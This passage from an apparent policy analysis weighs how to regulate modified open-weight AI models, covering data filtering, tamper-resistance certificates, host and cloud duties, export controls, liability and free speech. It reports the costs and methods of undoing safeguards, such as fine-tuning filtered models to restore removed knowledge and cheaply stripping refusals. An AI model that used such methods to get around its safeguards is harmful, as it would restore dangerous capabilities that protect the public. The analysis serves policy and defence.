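A licence that relied on filtering training data would have to set its requirements before training began, because a developer can't filter the data of a model it has already trained. The developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed. The licence would not affect unfiltered models that people have already downloaded, which remain the easier choice for an attacker until filtered models become much more capable.

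### The price of putting it back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of what their models were trained on, is not very much. The EU's one-third threshold for modifiers would be some 600 times higher. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat 305 million tokens of fine-tuning as enough to reverse the safeguard and estimate that one run would cost about $50.

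The estimate assumes that the attacker already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text could be the main obstacle. Other researchers spent more than $200,000 preparing the question set and specialist documents that O'Brien's team used, and those were fairly harmless stand-ins. The team suggests that assembling good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Nobody has measured how hard this would be, though it matters more than the price of computing.

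Even if restoring the removed knowledge is expensive, the expense might protect less than it seems to, because only one person has to pay it. Suppose it costs $50,000. If the first person to do it posts the resulting model, everyone else gets it free, and the average cost across 10,000 users is $5. The expense protects best against people who want the knowledge for themselves and would rather not draw attention by sharing it.

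Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. At the larger sizes, filtering clearly reduced performance on viral proteins and barely changed it on others, though most of the loss came from one family of viruses.

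Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, which is mildly encouraging, but it was almost nothing for the smallest model. The sequences were easy to get because they came from a standard research database.

The newest method, reported in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026), combines both ideas. It filters the training data and also uses some of the discarded documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step makes the model worse at predicting those documents. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and counted how many tokens of medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

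| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows quickly with model size, and general performance hardly suffered, except in biology, the subject nearest to medicine. The trend would be important if it continued up to models a thousand times larger, but that is a long way to extrapolate from four small models.

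In absolute terms, the improvement is tiny. By the formula for training compute used earlier, fine-tuning the largest of these models on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3×10¹⁶ operations, or less than half a minute on an H100 running at half its peak speed. (On medical exam questions the suppressed model stayed somewhat behind the filtered one even after longer fine-tuning, so the token count may understate the protection.)

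### What a certificate would have to state

A regulator might still want to credit developers for making tampering harder. Qi and colleagues suggest the ratings for household safes as a model. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

For an AI model, the equivalent claim would be that the worst-case score W described earlier stays below the limit L for every attacker with a budget of up to B. A certificate would need at least four entries to make that claim checkable.

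| Entry | Invented example | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's budget | $20,000 of computing, 300 million tokens of specialist text, two experienced engineers | Any good estimate of what dangerous text costs to assemble |
| Methods tried | Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data, supplied documents, and both together, with 20 runs of each | An agreed list; most studies test mainly fine-tuning |
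| Capability regained | At most 25% of the gap between guessing and an unprotected model | Tests of practical ability instead of exam questions |
| Expiry date | 12 months after testing | Data on how fast attacks improve |

The third entry depends heavily on which result the tester reports. Let s be the model's score after an attack, u the unprotected model's score and g the score from guessing. The share of the capability regained is then

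R = (s − g) / (u − g)

For TAR in biosecurity, the average score after attacks was 35.2%, which gives R = (35.2 − 25) / (70.5 − 25), or about 22%. The best runs in the re-evaluation scored above 60%, so R was at least 77%. TAR's average would have met the 25% limit in the example, although TAR failed badly against attackers who tried more than once. A certificate should report the attackers' best result, and someone other than the developer should do the testing.

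TAR also shows why a certificate needs an expiry date. Its inventors published it in August 2024, and the re-evaluation appeared by December, so a one-year certificate issued at publication would have been wrong for most of its term. The comparison with safes also overstates the protection these safeguards give. A burglar has 15 minutes because somebody may come, but a person with a model's weights can work undisturbed for as long as they like and start again from a fresh copy after every failure.

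Current measurements can't certify that a safeguard will withstand a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for testing models under tampering, and no set of tests that covers the full range of known methods. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. Studies also lack a common measure of resistance. Filtering withstood fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but only about a hundred thousand in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments. Both figures may be right, because the models, subjects and measures of recovery were all different, but a regulator could not compare them directly.

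Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that it is far too early to dismiss these methods, and they call for more investment in them and shared standards for open release. That seems fair, given how much better filtering has worked than anything researchers tried before it. In the meantime, a worst-case test before release is a safer basis for approval, because it doesn't require assuming that the safeguards will hold. If filtering has kept dangerous knowledge out of a model, the model will still do well on that test.

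A more modest certificate may already be feasible. It would state that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data doesn't restore a filtered model's knowledge of a named field. The encyclopedia test in *Deep Ignorance* is a first version of the evidence this would require. A hospital or software firm that modified a certified model could then skip the tests for that field, but it would still have to check the model's refusals on subjects such as fraud and malware, because filtering doesn't protect those refusals.

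## Controlling hosting, cloud services and exports

Hundreds of thousands of people modify models, but only a few companies host the results where others can easily find them, and not many more rent out the machines required for the largest models. A regulator who can't reach the modifiers could put duties on these companies instead. The companies are easy to locate, have revenue to lose, and can act on a model without knowing who made it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which defends a mix of open and closed models, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

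This argument is more convincing for a company that runs a model, which can read requests and block answers, than for one that only stores the files and sees only downloads.

### What a host could have to do

The lightest requirement would be to record which model a fine-tune came from. Hugging Face already has a field for this, and many uploaders fill it in. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, roughly 40% of new derivative models there descend from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. If an original model turned out to be dangerous, these records would help the host find its descendants. Uploaders can leave the field blank or lie, but the host can often catch them by comparing weights, because light fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly. The host can't learn from this comparison whether the model still refuses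 anything.

To find that out, the host would have to test the model. If a few hundred secret requests took one H100 chip ten minutes, the test would cost 50 cents at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. Testing all 200,000 text-generation models that Hugging Face hosted in mid-2025 would cost about $100,000, plus extra for the few very large ones.

Some uploads would be awkward to test. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* explains that many "models" on the site are small files of adjustments to someone else's model. The host would have to find the right original and combine the two before testing. A model that behaves well until someone adds a secret phrase would still pass. Labelling the models that failed would warn someone building a school app, but it would also help a poisoner find them. The host could avoid this by showing the warning on the model's page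 but not in search results.

A host could also restrict access, for instance by asking downloaders for identification and a reason. This deters casual users and leaves a record of who took the file. But if 5,000 people get access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is over 99%. LLaMA was released under similar restrictions, and its weights leaked within a week.

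Taking down a model stops new downloads of that copy from that site, but the host must then keep the model from being uploaded again. Hosts usually store a fingerprint of each removed file, a short code computed from its contents, and block any upload that matches, but changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint. A host could compare the weights more loosely, but as long as the original model stays online, anyone can strip its refusals again in minutes and upload a fresh version. Takedowns therefore work best when distributing the original is also unlawful, for example because it failed a worst-case test.

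Models also move between hosts. In 2025 CivitAI, a site for image-generation models, banned deepfake models of real people, but the ban mostly moved them elsewhere. The publication Transformer found that users had copied many of them to Hugging Face as part of an effort to archive CivitAI, and a public tool let anyone search the archive.

### Hugging Face's policy in practice

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. In July 2025, Transformer nevertheless found a model on the site for making sexual images with the likeness of a teenage actress. It had been there for almost five months. After the reporters sent the company a list of web addresses, it removed some of the models but not all.

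Hugging Face's policy on models with their refusals removed seems looser still. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, while many others labelled as having no safeguards remained. This suggests that it acts when an uploader advertises a harmful purpose and otherwise tolerates missing refusals. That may be a reasonable policy for a private company, since such models have defensive uses, but an uploader can avoid removal by writing a blander description.

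Hugging Face also runs some models on its own machines through a feature called Spaces, where it has far more control. In June 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces by asking them to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited checked their output. The group also put up a decoy tool that recorded requests without producing images. The tool received 1,081 requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

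These results show that a host may do little filtering even on its own machines when no law requires it. The tools tested were image tools, so the results don't show how language models without refusals behave on the site. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face probably makes a stricter voluntary policy less likely, because Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights.

A modest law would require hosts to remove a model within a day or two of an official notice, but not to search for others. It would have ended the five-month case soon after someone complained. Hugging Face could comply easily, but a regulator would have to write the notices and would need a legal standard for what a host must remove.

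### What licence terms can do

A model's original developer can attach conditions to its weights, such as a ban on removing refusals. Companies with lawyers tend to respect such terms. If someone breaches them, the developer has grounds to ask a host to take the copy down, and the host can agree without deciding whether the model is dangerous.

The terms achieve little against other people. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this. To enforce a licence, the developer has to find the person who broke it, sue in a court with jurisdiction over them, and consider the result worth the legal bill. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because a training run, not a human author, sets the numbers. Someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed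 to the licence.

Some developers don't try to restrict use. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the work for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. A regulator could make stricter terms a condition of approval, but this would mainly bind the firms already least likely to cause trouble.

### California's disclosure law as a comparison

California has combined a compulsory licence term with a duty on hosts in a law about a different safeguard. SB 942, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must put a hidden disclosure in the output so that people can check whether it came from AI.

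A maker that licenses its system to someone else must require by contract that the licensee keep the disclosure feature working. If the maker learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer add the disclosure, the maker must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The maker is liable for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a maker that ignores a known breach for 30 days could owe $150,000. If a licensee keeps using the system after losing its licence, officials can seek a court order and their legal costs.

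AB 853, a 2025 amendment, postponed these duties to August 2026 and added one for hosts. From 1 January 2027, a platform that offers the code or weights of generative AI systems for download may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output.

A law on refusals could copy this structure. The original developer would have to revoke the licence of anyone it knew had removed the refusals, and hosts would have to stop offering the modified model. The host's duty matters more, because the file still works after its licence is revoked and an anonymous modifier would be hard to serve with a court order. The MIT licence has no provision for revocation, so a duty to revoke would push developers of regulated models away from standard open-source licences.

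As with duties on modifiers, a regulator would have to send notices, because both duties apply only to what a company knows.

Disclosures are also easier to check than refusals. A host only needs to generate one picture and run it through the free detection tool that SB 942 requires the maker to provide. Partial success is also more useful with disclosures. If California gets disclosures into 90% of AI pictures, people can identify most of them, whereas if 90% of the copies of a dangerous model are removed, a poisoner can still get one of the rest.

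### Mirrors and foreign hosts

MacCarthy thinks a ban on dangerous open-weight models could work because people would have to get them from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft. American law can reach all of these. He quotes AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that weights are "shared globally in minutes" after publication, so a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

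MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people disobey, and he thinks the gun bans have greatly improved public safety. A ban on dangerous models would push them into the parts of the internet that trade in stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies and users don't go.

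He is probably right about ordinary companies, and the effect on them would have some value because it would also reduce accidents with dangerous models. But he overstates how much an attacker depends on American services. People can share a file directly or post it on a foreign site (a mirror), and a Chinese developer can simply publish at home. The comparison with stolen cards is also too favourable, because a card thief has to keep returning to the market as banks cancel cards, while someone who wants a model has to find it only once.

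The administration has reportedly considered a cruder version of host liability. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a possible order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Because liability would depend on a model's nationality, the order would cover a Chinese model that passed every safety test but not an American model with its refusals removed.

### Who needs rented machines

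How far cloud companies can help depends on the size of the model. A computer generally has to hold all of a model's weights in memory to run it at a usable speed, so the memory needed is roughly the number of weights times the size of each. Many developers publish weights that take two bytes each. Users can compress them to about half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality.

| Weights in the model | Memory, compressed | Memory, uncompressed | H100 chips needed, at 80 GB each |
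|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 16 GB | 1 (or a laptop) |
| 100 billion | 50 GB | 200 GB | 1 to 3 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 2,000 GB | 7 to 25 |

(A real system also needs some working memory, so these are minimums.)

Few individuals own the seven H100s needed to run a trillion-weight model, but renting them costs about $21 an hour. Someone who wants to use such a model with its refusals removed will usually rely on a company that could check who they are. If the largest models are also the most dangerous, customer checks would cover the models for which they are most useful.

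These controls do nothing about small models. NTIA notes that people make AI-generated child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images with models that have well under 10 billion weights. Models of that size can run on home computers, and so will any future model of similar size that contains dangerous knowledge.

A cloud company that rents out bare machines also can't easily tell what a customer runs on them. It could inspect them, but hospitals and banks rent the same machines on the understanding that nobody will. The amount of computing used reveals little. Using a modified model on seven chips for five hours takes 35 chip-hours, while training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 56 million on the assumptions used earlier. A reporting rule designed to detect large training runs would therefore not cover such use.

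The US government has focused on large training runs and on China. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but the rule never took effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing congressional interest in restricting remote access to advanced computing from abroad. It also notes that the government had just reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which sent mixed signals about its aims.

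Checks make more sense at companies that sell access to a particular model. SC Media says the company that rents out large models with their refusals removed lacks robust identity checks. Because that company chose the models, it knows what its customers are using, and it could verify security firms and keep records without inspecting anyone's private machine. But if only some companies had to do this, customers could switch to one that didn't. The Manhattan Institute notes that any firm with servers can offer an open-weight model, and that competition between cloud giants and specialist firms pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Companies therefore have little money to spend on voluntary checks.

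### Export controls after publication

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad, or to share them with foreigners within the country. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles, and that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He thinks export controls can still work if they are applied at the right points. *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, a Dog Shirt Daily newsletter that carries a summary of his article, gives two examples of such points: the supply of computing power and services that help users customise models.

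One legal obstacle is that American export rules generally exempt material that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. The withdrawn 2025 export rule kept this exemption for published weights, although whether a model qualified depended partly on its licence, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). This could penalise cautious developers, because those who forbid people to pass the weights on might lose the exemption.

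Just Security argues that controls on open models would end open release, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. It adds that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

Khawam's two points of control fit some modifications much better than others. Someone abroad needs a lot of computing power, and perhaps a company's help, to train a large model on virology papers or run it for thousands of users, but needs neither if they only want to remove its refusals.

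American influence over computing is real but easy to exaggerate. American Action Forum, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, puts American firms' share of global AI computing capacity at 96% in late 2025. The figure is based on who makes the chips, with Nvidia accounting for 67%, Google 18% and Amazon 11%. But many of Nvidia's chips belong to other companies, some of them abroad, and the American government can most easily refuse an export licence before the chips leave the country.

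### The June 2026 directive

An export control order took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department relied on powers over emerging technologies and over items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

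The reported trigger was a failure of safeguards. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's protections that might help with cyberattacks. Anthropic said the behaviour was already widely available from other models. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research. A second letter, on 26 June, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos. National Law Review reports that Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards.

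Officials thus withdrew a closed model within a day of deciding to, by writing to one company. No regulator could do that to an open-weight model. The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, which Lawfare describes as the market's reply. Preparing a release in a day would have been hard, so the timing was probably a coincidence. Still, customers who had just lost Fable could see the advantage of a model that nobody can switch off.

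The episode also shows that a rule based on nationality, or on who counts as a trusted security firm, works only if companies have already verified their customers. Anthropic had not done so, and a control aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from controls on foreigners inside the country because it worried about the effect on business.

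The legal basis is uncertain. Export law deals with transfers of identifiable things, such as a file or a chip, and Anthropic's weights never left its control when a customer abroad typed a question. Mondaq calls treating access to a model as an export novel. Hoefer worries that a series of private letters can become a rule that nobody has debated. The Commerce Department never published this letter, so outsiders can't tell whether its reasoning would apply to an American company that runs a modified open-weight model for foreign customers. If it did, the government could use the same power against the rental company.

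China may soon restrict its own exports too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for 26, and exporters must register in the meantime, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Licensing Chinese technology abroad requires registration, but it is unclear whether releasing an AI model free to the public counts as an export. If it does, and officials start refusing permission, foreign hosts would get fewer new Chinese weights and American limits on hosting would be harder to evade, though models already released would remain in circulation.

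## Punishing harm and criminal use instead of licensing modifications

Approvals, duties on modifiers and controls on hosts all aim to stop people from making or spreading dangerous models. A government could instead let anyone modify a model and publish the result, and act only against people who use a model to commit a crime or whose carelessness with it injures someone.

### The case for leaving modification alone

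Removing a model's refusals doesn't injure anyone by itself. The harm comes from what people do with the answers, and poisoning, fraud and breaking into computers were crimes long before language models existed. A licence would also delay everyone, including police and security firms, which have lawful uses for models that don't refuse.

Truth on the Market argues that common claims about open models point policymakers "toward the wrong tools for addressing AI misuse". The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to NTIA calls the distinction between open and closed models "somewhat arbitrary" and argues that the Constitution limits the government's power to restrict the publication of open models.

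*Responsibility follows control*, a post on the blog dri.es, makes a more moderate version of the argument by comparing AI to cars. Manufacturers certify their vehicles, drivers must stay below an alcohol limit, and a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can sometimes be liable for the crash. Each rule "targets the actor who controls a particular decision". The post says that blocking a model's release "should rarely be used". The comparison is good, but it doesn't fully support leaving modification unlicensed, because drivers need a licence even if they have never hurt anyone.

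Criminal law can sometimes apply before anyone is harmed. In the United States it is a crime to try to make a biological weapon, or to distribute instructions for making one with the intent that somebody use them in a violent federal crime. A person who removed a model's refusals for a friend planning an attack might well be guilty of the second offence. Someone who posts the same model for anybody to download usually has no such intent, so the offence doesn't cover most people who remove refusals.

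Williams and colleagues consider a related option: governments would add no new rules for modifiers but would clarify how tort law, the law on compensating people for injuries, applies to them. They like that this would keep regulation narrow but think it may not be enough.

### The UK's offence

The UK has now enacted its offence for models made to produce child abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. That seems wide enough to cover a model's weights, a small file of adjustments to somebody else's model, and a website that runs either. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

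The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page, but at the end of July the official text still marked this section as not in force. (Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 29 June as the date the Act takes effect. For this section, the official text is the better guide.)

The offence requires no register or licence because it depends on what someone made the model for. If someone fine-tunes an image model on abuse images, the prosecutor can prove the purpose from their training data, messages and descriptions of the result. Nobody has to measure compute or compare the model with the original. A furniture shop that fine-tunes the same model on pictures of chairs has nothing to file. The original developer probably isn't liable either, even if its model can produce illegal images, because it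 didn't make the model for that use.

A defendant who relies on one of the defences has to prove it. Which ones are available depends on what the person did.

| Defence | Making or adapting | Possessing | Supplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received it unasked and didn't keep it unreasonably long | No | Yes | No |
| Didn't know, or have cause to suspect, what it was | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
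| Acted for the security services, or for Ofcom's online safety work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these is written for an AI company that wants to test how easily people could turn its own model into an image generator of this kind. The company could argue that it was preventing crime, but this would be risky. While the bill was in Parliament, ministers proposed a separate scheme for authorised testing, which suggests they saw the problem. A similar offence for other dangerous models would need a clear exemption for testers, because a worst-case test requires building the dangerous version.

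Hosts are exempt if they didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly remove it once they do. This has much the same effect as the notice-and-removal duty described earlier, except that a host that knows about the upload and doesn't remove it risks prosecution. Osborne Clarke (2026) notes that the offence applies to companies as well as individuals, and that a director who consented to a company's offence commits it too. British nationals and companies can also commit it abroad.

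Private copies remain hard to find. The same Act lets border officers require travellers to unlock their devices if the officers reasonably suspect them of carrying abuse images, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Few people would accept similar searches for a chatbot whose refusals had been removed.

The offence suits abuse images because almost nobody may lawfully make them, so a model built to produce them has hardly any lawful use. A legislature could also ban models adapted for designing biological weapons, but a model fine-tuned for lawful vaccine research might look much the same, so prosecutors would have to rely on what its maker intended. General refusal removal doesn't adapt a model for any particular crime. Widening the offence to cover models adapted to answer dangerous requests would amount to the ban on publishing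 discussed earlier, with the same difficulties.

### Product liability in the European Union

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary.

A company might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and sell it as a wellbeing chatbot. Suppose the fine-tuning accidentally weakens the model's refusals, and the chatbot gives a customer advice that leads to an injury. The customer's lawyer first has to show that the chatbot is a product. This is easy because, under the directive's preamble, reproduced by Lexaris, software is a product even when customers use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system is treated as a manufacturer.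 Information and "mere source code" are not products. It is less clear whether a file of weights is a product if somebody supplies it without software to run it.

Next, the lawyer has to identify a manufacturer. DataGuidance, a legal research service, quotes a definition that includes anyone who develops a product or puts their name on it as its maker. The company does both. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. This includes modifications made through software. The modified product counts as newly supplied, so the company couldn't avoid the rules by pointing out that the original model came out in 2025.

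The customer must then show that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury. Medically verified psychological harm counts, according to the legal blog Cyber Laws, and people whose injuries are slow to appear can have up to 25 years to claim instead of the usual ten.

The original developer may also be liable. If two companies are responsible for the same damage, the customer can recover all of it from either. But the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* lists an exemption for defects that appear after a manufacturer supplies its product, unless they come from something within its control, such as its own updates. A developer that published the weights and took no part in the fine-tuning would probably qualify for this exemption. One that ran the fine-tuning through a paid service would have a weaker case, because it kept control of the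 model.

Free software gets different treatment. The 2022 proposal, in the version on EU Monitor, excluded free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so as not to hamper innovation or research. Cyber Laws reports that the final directive keeps this exclusion, but that liability applies if somebody charges for the software or builds it into a commercial product. A hobbyist who gives away a modified model is therefore probably outside the directive, while a company that puts the hobbyist's model into an app is covered. (A model whose licence restricts how people may use it might not count as free and open-source, in which case the hobbyist would have to rely on not having supplied it commercially.)

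The exclusion makes sense for ordinary software, since few people would share code if they had to compensate everyone it injured. But it also exempts most people who deliberately remove refusals from models. Even without the exclusion, the directive would be hard to apply to a poisoning. The model the poisoner used worked as its maker intended, as a sharp knife does, so the victim would have trouble persuading a court that it was defective.

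### Negligence

Under the directive's text as published by the Council of the EU, an injured person can still bring claims under national rules that don't concern a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. In many countries the main such claim would be negligence, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury.

The duty is the hardest part to establish when a third person committed the crime. Courts are usually reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate act, but they make exceptions, such as when the defendant had control over the wrongdoer or supplied something dangerous with good reason to expect misuse. The second exception covers the bar in the car comparison, because its staff can see that the customer is drunk. Someone who posts a model for anyone to download can't observe the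 users that way, but a company that rents out a model without refusals is closer to the bar, especially if its records include a customer's repeated questions about an attack.

If there is a duty, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Learned Hand, an American judge, expressed this in 1947 as an inequality. A defendant is careless if they failed to take a precaution for which

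B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely put numbers into it, but it shows how differently the parties are placed. If the wellbeing company could have tested its chatbot for $500, and skipping the test left a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 million injury, the expected loss was $1,000 and the company should have run the test.

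| Defendant | Precaution | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that weakens refusals by accident | Test before launch | Small |
| Person who removes refusals on purpose | Leave them in, or don't publish | Lawful users lose the model |
| Original developer | Run a worst-case test | Up to about $1 million, if it copies OpenAI's |
| Original developer | Keep the weights private | The whole benefit of open release |
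| Host | Remove a model after a specific warning | Almost nothing |

Lawsuits look most promising against those who remove refusals by accident and hosts that ignore a warning, although in the United States a federal law, Section 230, protects hosts from many claims over what users post. An original developer that skipped a worst-case test would also be exposed to liability. A developer that ran the test and got a reassuring result would have a good defence, which gives developers a reason to test even where no regulator requires it.

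Causation is the next difficulty. In a civil case, the claimant generally has to show it is more likely than not that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a fraction p₀ of attackers would succeed without the model and p₁ succeed with it, the share of successful attacks that happened because of the model is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In the earlier example of 5 and 6 successes in 100, this is one in six, or 17%. It passes 50% only when the model more than doubles the success rate. Even if the novice trial's estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement on laboratory tasks applied to real attacks, the share would be only 29%. (The formula ignores people who wouldn't have tried at all without the model.)

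A claimant could still win with evidence about one attacker, such as a long record of the model correcting the attacker's mistakes. But people who run models on their own machines can delete those records. The modifier can also argue that the attacker would have used one of the thousands of similar copies online. California's Supreme Court dealt with a comparable problem in 1980, when people injured by a drug couldn't tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court let them claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. That wouldn't work well against anonymous uploaders, because a court couldn't find them to collect the money.

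### When the harm is very large

Liability deters people only as far as they can pay. If somebody has a chance q of a court holding them liable, causes damage D and owns assets worth W, the payment they can expect is

q × (the smaller of D and W)

With an invented 1% chance of liability, a hobbyist and a company face very different amounts.

| | $1 million of harm | $500 million of harm | $100 billion of harm |
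|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with $20,000 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Company with $1 billion | $10,000 | $5 million | $10 million |

The hobbyist has no more financial reason to worry about an epidemic than about a single injury. The company has good reason to avoid ordinary accidents, but its expected payment for the worst case is only 1% of what it would be if the company could pay in full. Compulsory insurance would help with the company, because an insurer would want to see test results before setting a price, but the hobbyist wouldn't buy the insurance.

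Criminal law works better than financial penalties against people with little money, because they can still be imprisoned. It still does little to deter attackers who expect to die or who don't expect the police to find them, and punishment can't undo any deaths they cause.

Supporters can reply that deterrence still works on companies and known publishers. Many people who post modified models use the same account name for years because they want the credit, and some give interviews about their work. A credible threat of prosecution would probably make some of them stop, or at least withhold the models most likely to help with a serious crime. A company that rents out models has even more to lose, and police can find its office.

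Licensing fine-tunes would act before the harm, but only on people willing to ask permission, and punishment would reach much the same people. Choosing punishment over licensing for modifiers therefore gives up less protection than the difference in timing suggests. The same isn't true for original developers, who can withhold a model's weights until somebody has tested them.

### Are weights speech?

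In the United States, a licensing rule would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Whether it would comply depends largely on whether publishing a model's weights counts as speech, which no court has settled.

The nearest precedent is from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) recounts that the government classed strong encryption as a munition, so he had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed that the restrictions were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never finished because the government had loosened the rules. Bernstein's situation closely matches that of a private person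 who wants to post a model, but the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

It was also about source code, which programmers write and read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are mainly instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a defence of California's SB 1047, also argues that humans neither write weights nor can read them, so weights don't carry a message from one person to another. On this view, courts should apply only intermediate scrutiny, which upholds a safety rule if it serves a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. The Lawfare article compares such a rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters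 burning effigies.

Barthold (2026) takes the opposite view in another Lawfare article, *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*. He argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are made from expression and produce expression. A court would then apply strict scrutiny to many rules on them, which means the government needs a compelling reason and must choose the least restrictive means that works. Barthold also defends the protection of what models write, and he expects most current proposals, such as bans on AI companions for minors, to fail that test. He thinks states have only a little room to act.

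Rozenshtein and the defenders of SB 1047 seem to have the better argument about weights. Their argument is weaker for a rule about refusals, because a regulator can tell whether a model refuses only by reading its outputs. If those outputs are protected, a rule that depends on which questions a model answers looks like a rule about content, whereas a compute threshold doesn't. The tests that best identify refusal removal are therefore the most open to legal challenge.

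Preventing an epidemic would surely count as a compelling reason. The government would have more trouble showing that a licence was the least restrictive means, since a challenger could ask why the criminal offences and civil claims described above weren't enough. The government could fairly answer that prosecutions and lawsuits come too late when the harm is from biological weapons, but it probably has no fair answer for scams.

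### A private person who wants to publish

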